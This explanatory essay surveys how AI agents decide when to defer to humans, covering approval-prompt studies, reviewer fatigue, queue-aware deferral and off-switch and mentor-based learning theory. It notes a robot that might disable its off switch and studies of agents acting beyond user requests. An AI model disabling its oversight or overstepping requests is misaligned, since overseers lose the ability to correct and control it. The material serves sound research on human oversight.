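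In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the top three labels. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% with the top three. Shorter lists seem to be part of the reason. The conformal sets for emotions averaged 2.49 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9% with a version that averaged 2.77. The sets helped most when they contained one label. They did not consistently save time.

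However, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time for emotions, which was better than people managed with any kind of help. The model also did better than people with help on names, so deferring to a person lowered accuracy in both tasks, even when the person had a good shortlist. With objects that the model recognized poorly, such as batteries and buckets, people tended to do worse with its help than without it.

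### Approving one action at a time

Many agents propose a single action and ask for permission. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a one-line raw command, which gives the user very little to judge. A plan or a preview of the changes gives the user much more to judge.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of plans. These rates don't prove that users were careless with commands or careful with plans, since most commands are probably safe and a user may reject a plan simply because they want a different approach. But a plan shows the user what the agent intends, so they can object before the agent has done any of the work.

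To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and an automated check blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
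|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If they had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People are valuable as a second check only if they catch dangerous commands that the first check misses.

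Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how any individual changed.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in a product it sells, so it had an interest in the outcome. The test was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

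Evidence from outside the company points the same way but is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable.

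Approval prompts can also leave out what the user is authorizing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to failures in user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Similarly, the prompt "Order from firm A?" doesn't show how many firms the agent checked or what the second-best one offered.

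People can do much better when prompts are few and clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. This is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them. Someone who sees one bad request among hundreds of good ones has much less reason to stay alert.

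An agent shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust.

### When the agent chooses to stop

Agents also stop without a permission rule that forces them to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies the reasons why Claude Code stopped, based on 500,000 completed turns up to early 2026:

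| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The most common reason for a handover was to offer what amounts to a shortlist, so this practice is already routine in programming. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented anyone from checking them against the conversations.

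The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of difficulty. But the data don't show that it stopped at the right times, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not have and that some of its questions may have been unnecessary. To judge its timing, researchers would need to know what would have happened if it had continued, and which harmful steps it took without stopping.

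As users gained experience, they apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. This approach works for code, which a programmer can usually test and restore, but not for the valve order, because by the time the head of purchasing notices a bad order, the company has to pay for it.

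### When questions pile up

All these forms of handover use the attention of people who have other work. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month for Facebook in 2023. Working 160 hours a month, each reviewer would have had to judge about seven posts a second for every post to be reviewed.

Platforms often send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time when few posts arrive and cause long delays when many do. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected harm from leaving it to the AI exceeds the estimated harm from delaying other posts. The estimated harm from delay rises with the number of similar posts already waiting, so the rule becomes more selective as the queue grows.

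Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the corresponding threshold for a language model backed by a queue of experts. If $b$ questions are waiting, an error costs $L$ and the experts are always right, the model should defer when its chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{M(b)}{L}$$

This is the earlier threshold, except that the loss from asking, $M(b)$, depends on the queue. $M(b)$ includes the review itself and the expected loss from the extra waiting that one more question causes.

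Suppose the head of purchasing answers one order an hour, each answer costs €1,000, and each hour that an order waits costs €100. An error costs €20,000, as before. If no further orders arrive, the thresholds are:

| Orders already waiting | Cost of asking | Defer if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,000 | 95% |
| 20 | €3,000 | 85% |
| 50 | €6,000 | 70% |

If more orders do arrive, asking is harder to justify, because each question also delays the ones behind it. Requests from Waymo's taxis backed up in this way. In a test on medical questions, Saketos and colleagues found that taking account of the queue made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next one arrived, but was essential for good results when they were slower.

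The queue also affects what the system can learn. In this model, the system gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the question and an expert gets to it. A system that relies on its own answers too early therefore stops receiving the expert feedback that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by treating the language model as less accurate than it appears until it has enough expert answers.

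Their experts never tire, whereas one example expert in the fatigue model by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95%, then declines toward 50% and does not recover until the next session.

Asking for fewer reviews can be safer when the reviewer gets tired. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), an automated filter scores 125 possible actions by programming agents and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but after a certain number of reviews, each additional one lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

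| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result depends on the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and no one has measured such a curve for people who review agents' actions. It also depends on the filter being better than chance. If the filter chose actions at random, sending the reviewer every action would be safest even in this simulation, because an exhausted reviewer still catches a fifth of the dangerous ones.

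A long queue and a tired reviewer both lower the threshold for acting, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. If the reviewer's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% while the cost of asking rises from €1,000 to €3,000, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. When an error would be very severe, the agent should consider abstaining instead of acting.

A company can also reduce the number of questions by having people decide in advance how an agent should handle certain kinds of actions. Yan tested this by having one group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action.

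The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases one at a time. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. A head of purchasing who told the agent never to order from uncertified firms would remove those firms from every later decision, while one who told it to ask about them would have more requests to review.

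## Can asking for help guarantee that an agent avoids disaster?

So far, the purchasing agent has asked the head of purchasing because a rule or threshold required it. An agent that maximizes expected value will also ask if it expects the answer to improve the result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this happens, using a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off.

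### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which is worth $U_a$ to the human. The human knows this value, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot wants the best result for the human and has three choices:

- It can act immediately, which gives the human $U_a$.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which gives $U_a$, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.
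- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.

Suppose the purchasing agent has picked a firm but doesn't know whether the head of purchasing cares more about price or delivery. It thinks the order has a 70% chance of being worth €10,000 to the company and a 30% chance of being worth −€20,000. Placing the order without asking is worth €1,000 on average. If the head of purchasing would approve the order only if it was good, asking first is worth $0.7 \times 10{,}000$, or €7,000. That is €6,000 better, minus the cost of asking, which the game leaves out.

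Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps less as the robot becomes more confident, and the human must then be more reliable for waiting to be worthwhile. The table uses the same two values for the order and assumes the person is equally reliable with good and bad orders.

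| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Gain from asking a perfect person | Asking is better if the person is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | €6,000 | 54% of the time |
| 90% | €2,000 | 82% of the time |
| 99% | €200 | 98% of the time |
| 100% | €0 | Never better |

An overconfident agent therefore stops asking when it most needs to. Suppose an order has a 70% chance of turning out well, the agent believes the chance is 99%, and the person it could ask is right 95% of the time. The agent places the order without asking because it expects this to be about €300 better, but it is actually €5,350 worse on average.

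An unreliable person can also make asking pointless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would have little to do with whether the car was driving well. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its gain from waiting is

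$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human's decision has nothing to do with the action's value, the first term is zero and waiting can't help. With a perfectly rational human and a mean of €10,000, the gain is about €4,000 if the standard deviation is €20,000, but only about €40 if it is €5,000.

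A designer might try to make an agent ask more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this lowers the value the agent produces, more sharply when it has more actions to choose from. An agent that disregards evidence about what the person wants also can't tell which action to propose, so with 1,000 suppliers to choose from, it might pick one almost at random to propose.

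The game has only one decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the human's wishes another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

Over many decisions, an agent also has to learn which actions are dangerous, and it can't always learn this by trying them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that causes a permanent loss once the agent enters it. Suppose that in one world, action A earns a reward of 1 every day, and action B leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't guarantee a good result, because it can find out only by risking the trap.

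Most theories of learning by trial and error avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone regularly resets it. Kosoy points out that algorithms that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. A large action space makes this worse because having more untried actions makes it more likely that at least one leads to a trap.

The agent can avoid this experiment if it has a *mentor*, a supervisor who, when asked, shows it what they would do in the current situation. But a mentor who had to answer every time would be doing the agent's job, so the agent has to become safe while asking less and less often.

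### Asking less often without losing safety

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that makes $T$ decisions. In each situation $x_t$, it either takes an action $y_t$ itself or asks the mentor, who would take action $\pi^m(x_t)$. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids disaster in situation $x$. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding disaster throughout, minus its own:

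$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The goal is for both the expected regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. A low average risk isn't enough, because small risks add up over many decisions.

The agent never observes these probabilities, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an answer for one situation is almost as good in a similar one:

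$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two situations and $L$ is a constant. If $L = 0.1$ and the distance is 0.01, using the old answer changes the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a disaster. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case the mentor is safe and the agent almost certainly isn't. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and learning which one doesn't help the agent in any other section.

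Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in about 90% of its decisions, and half of those guesses are wrong. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess has an average risk of disaster of 1 in 40,000. But after 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided disaster, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

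This construction needs a mentor whose behavior can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "choose the certified firm if the pressure is above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1. With this measure, the result also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places. That condition is unnecessary with a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

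The algorithm then combines two methods:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. It usually follows policies with high weights. This limits how often it differs from the mentor.
2. Before it acts, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action. If there isn't one, it asks. This limits the harm from each difference.

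Together, these make the expected regret approach zero as $T$ grows. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the regret bound is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on the number of questions to $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows these powers of $T$ for a million decisions, without constants.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Regret factor | Question factor |
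|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten numbers, the regret factor would reach 0.01 only after $10^{42}$ decisions. These are upper bounds, so a real agent could do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The same guarantee with 1,000 actions

Plaut and colleagues first prove the result for two actions, then extend it to more actions with *one-versus-rest*, a standard method that runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action. The copy for firm A predicts only whether the mentor would choose firm A. If no copy needs to ask and at least one predicts "yes", the agent takes one of the actions that got a "yes". Otherwise it asks the mentor.

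If every copy is right, exactly one predicts "yes" and the agent does what the mentor would do. But any copy can be wrong or need to ask, so the bounds on regret and questions are both multiplied by the number of actions. With 1,000 firms and situations described by one number, the question factor for a million decisions rises from 100,000 to 100 million. That is 100 questions per decision, so the bound no longer limits how often the agent asks. The agent would need a billion times as many decisions to offset the same multiplication in the regret bound.

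A company could reduce the multiplier to 20 by restricting the agent to 20 approved firms. Better mathematics might also help, because one-versus-rest treats the firms as unrelated even when they are nearly identical.

### When actions change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations, and the only goal is to avoid disaster. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent's actions determine which situations follow, with no resets, and also require the agent to earn rewards. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters a trap on the first day can't make up for it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

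The proof builds the agent in three steps. It starts with an ordinary algorithm that learns the mentor's choices from feedback after every decision. It then shows that the algorithm can learn from occasional random questions instead. Finally, it adds questions in unfamiliar situations, which makes the extra risk of disaster approach zero.

The last step shows that an algorithm with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The agent can earn less by reaching worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it reaches. If its actions nearly always lead where the mentor's would, it rarely ends up somewhere worse. Ending up somewhere worse can lose it at most the rewards of all $T$ steps, so its expected loss is at most about $T$ times the bound on the extra risk. If that bound is 0.1%, the expected loss is at most about 0.1% of the highest possible total reward.

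The bounds on lost reward and on questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, again without constants, that is about 32,000 if one number describes each situation ($n = 1$) and 530,000 if ten do ($n = 10$). Both figures must also be multiplied by the number of actions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when $n$ is large, bounds like these barely improve on asking every time, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

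### Learning what the advisor would never do

Kosoy's earlier method can do better than the mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a chance $\epsilon$ of taking an optimal action.

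The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it hasn't yet discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under even one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average as it plans further ahead. Making the planning horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on regret per step to a tenth, but multiplies the main term in the bound on delegations by ten. Multiplying the number of actions by 100 raises the regret bound by a factor of at most about 3 and the delegation bound by a factor of at most about 32, which is much better than one-versus-rest.

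But multiplying the number of hypotheses by 100 raises both bounds more than a thousandfold, and agents with large action spaces usually need many hypotheses. If each of 1,000 firms could independently be honest or fraudulent, there would be about $10^{301}$ combinations. Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states, whereas the 2025 result allows infinitely many.

### Pessimism about anything new

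*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many models of the world, as long as the true one is among them. The agent considers just enough of its most probable models to cover a fraction $\beta$ of its total belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It defers to a mentor if that plan's worst-case value is zero, and sometimes if it thinks the mentor could do much better.

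This makes the agent avoid causing events that have never happened before. For a possible event $E$, such as an order that bankrupts the company, one possible model matches the true world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before $E$ happens, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the truth, so the agent gets no evidence against it. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the model, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers.

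Let $w_E$ be the probability that the agent initially gives this model. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Nobody has to define $E$ in advance, although it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its chance of deferring approaches zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. The calculations are also intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

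The method doesn't distinguish between good and bad novelty. If nobody has ordered from a firm before, the agent may leave the first order to the mentor even if the firm is excellent.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the method and also shows how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent believes rewards as low as $-L$ are possible. After a run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so that it can learn from what mentors do. Over $T$ steps, the share on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$.

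The random handovers become rarer only slowly. At step one million, the agent has a 1% chance per step of starting one. If it discounts rewards by 1% per step, each handover at that point lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor is in control about 70% of the time. At step one billion, a mentor is still in control about a quarter of the time.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Effect of more actions or models |
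|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, both papers | Mentor's policy is from a known, simple class; agent can recognize similar situations | Nearly as safe as the mentor and, in the later paper, nearly as much reward | Bounds proportional to the number of actions |
| Kosoy | Finite list of hypotheses; advisor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly the best possible reward | Grows slowly with actions, fast with hypotheses |
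| Cohen and Hutter | True model is on an infinite list | Eventually at least the mentor's reward; probably no new disasters | No rate; less probable models require more pessimism |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | True model is on an infinite list | Nearly the best mentor's reward; agent causes no simple new event before a mentor does | Number of actions doesn't appear in the bound; less probable true models raise it |

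### Mentors who make mistakes

These guarantees make an agent only about as safe as its mentor. If the head of purchasing has a 10% chance of ordering from a disastrous firm at some point, an agent with zero regret has the same 10% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a company without a mentor who is almost always safe should perhaps not use such an agent.

Kosoy's agent could even make a mentor's rare mistake routine, because it treats an action as safe if the mentor has any chance of taking it. If the head of purchasing chooses a fraudulent firm in one order out of 1,000, the agent may conclude that the firm is safe and choose it every time. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can have several mentors and learns to match the best of them, but its safety guarantee covers only events that all of them would avoid, so one careless mentor can weaken that guarantee.

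In simulations from *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), when an expert made random mistakes, its choices were at worst no help to the agent. An adversarial expert could leave the agent worse off than if it had learned nothing from the expert, because it misled the agent about which world it was in.

Plaut and colleagues also assume in their models that the mentor follows one fixed policy. A tired reviewer who approves an order in the afternoon that they would have rejected in the morning doesn't fit this assumption.

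### Mentors who can't search the options either

A mentor doesn't have to evaluate all 1,000 firms. The head of purchasing can name a firm that has delivered reliably for years, which is much easier than finding the best firm or recognizing every fraud. Cohen and Hutter similarly point out that a supervisor who watches an agent and intervenes may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out that sequence themselves.

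However, the agent then inherits the mentor's narrow knowledge. If the head of purchasing considers only 20 familiar firms, the agent in Plaut and colleagues' models learns to do about as well as someone who chooses among those 20. Kosoy's stronger guarantee no longer applies if the best firm is one of the other 980, because the advisor has no chance of choosing it.

The agent also has to notice when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a new situation is from past ones. If its measure rates an oxygen valve as similar to a water valve, it will treat the oxygen order as familiar and won't ask for help. The researchers describe reliable detection of unfamiliar situations as a major open problem.

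### Mentors who answer too late

In all these models, the mentor acts immediately. A real mentor can take hours to respond, and a disaster can happen in the meantime. An agent is also likely to ask most often when it is new, because few situations are familiar, so a company that starts many agents at once should expect many questions at once.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains and gets 0. The policy works in familiar situations, and its results change gradually as situations become less familiar. An agent that always acts in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough.

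Liaw and Plaut's cautious algorithm acts only when a situation is close enough to familiar ones and its past results don't already show that acting is harmful. Its average regret approaches zero if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be good, and they conclude that it should always abstain.

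The result depends on abstaining always being safe, and it isn't safe for a driverless taxi stopped in a traffic lane or a factory that is running out of valves. If nobody answers before the purchasing agent's deadline, neither guessing nor waiting is safe. The company would have to create a safe default beforehand, such as a standing order with a trusted firm that goes out automatically unless someone chooses a better option.
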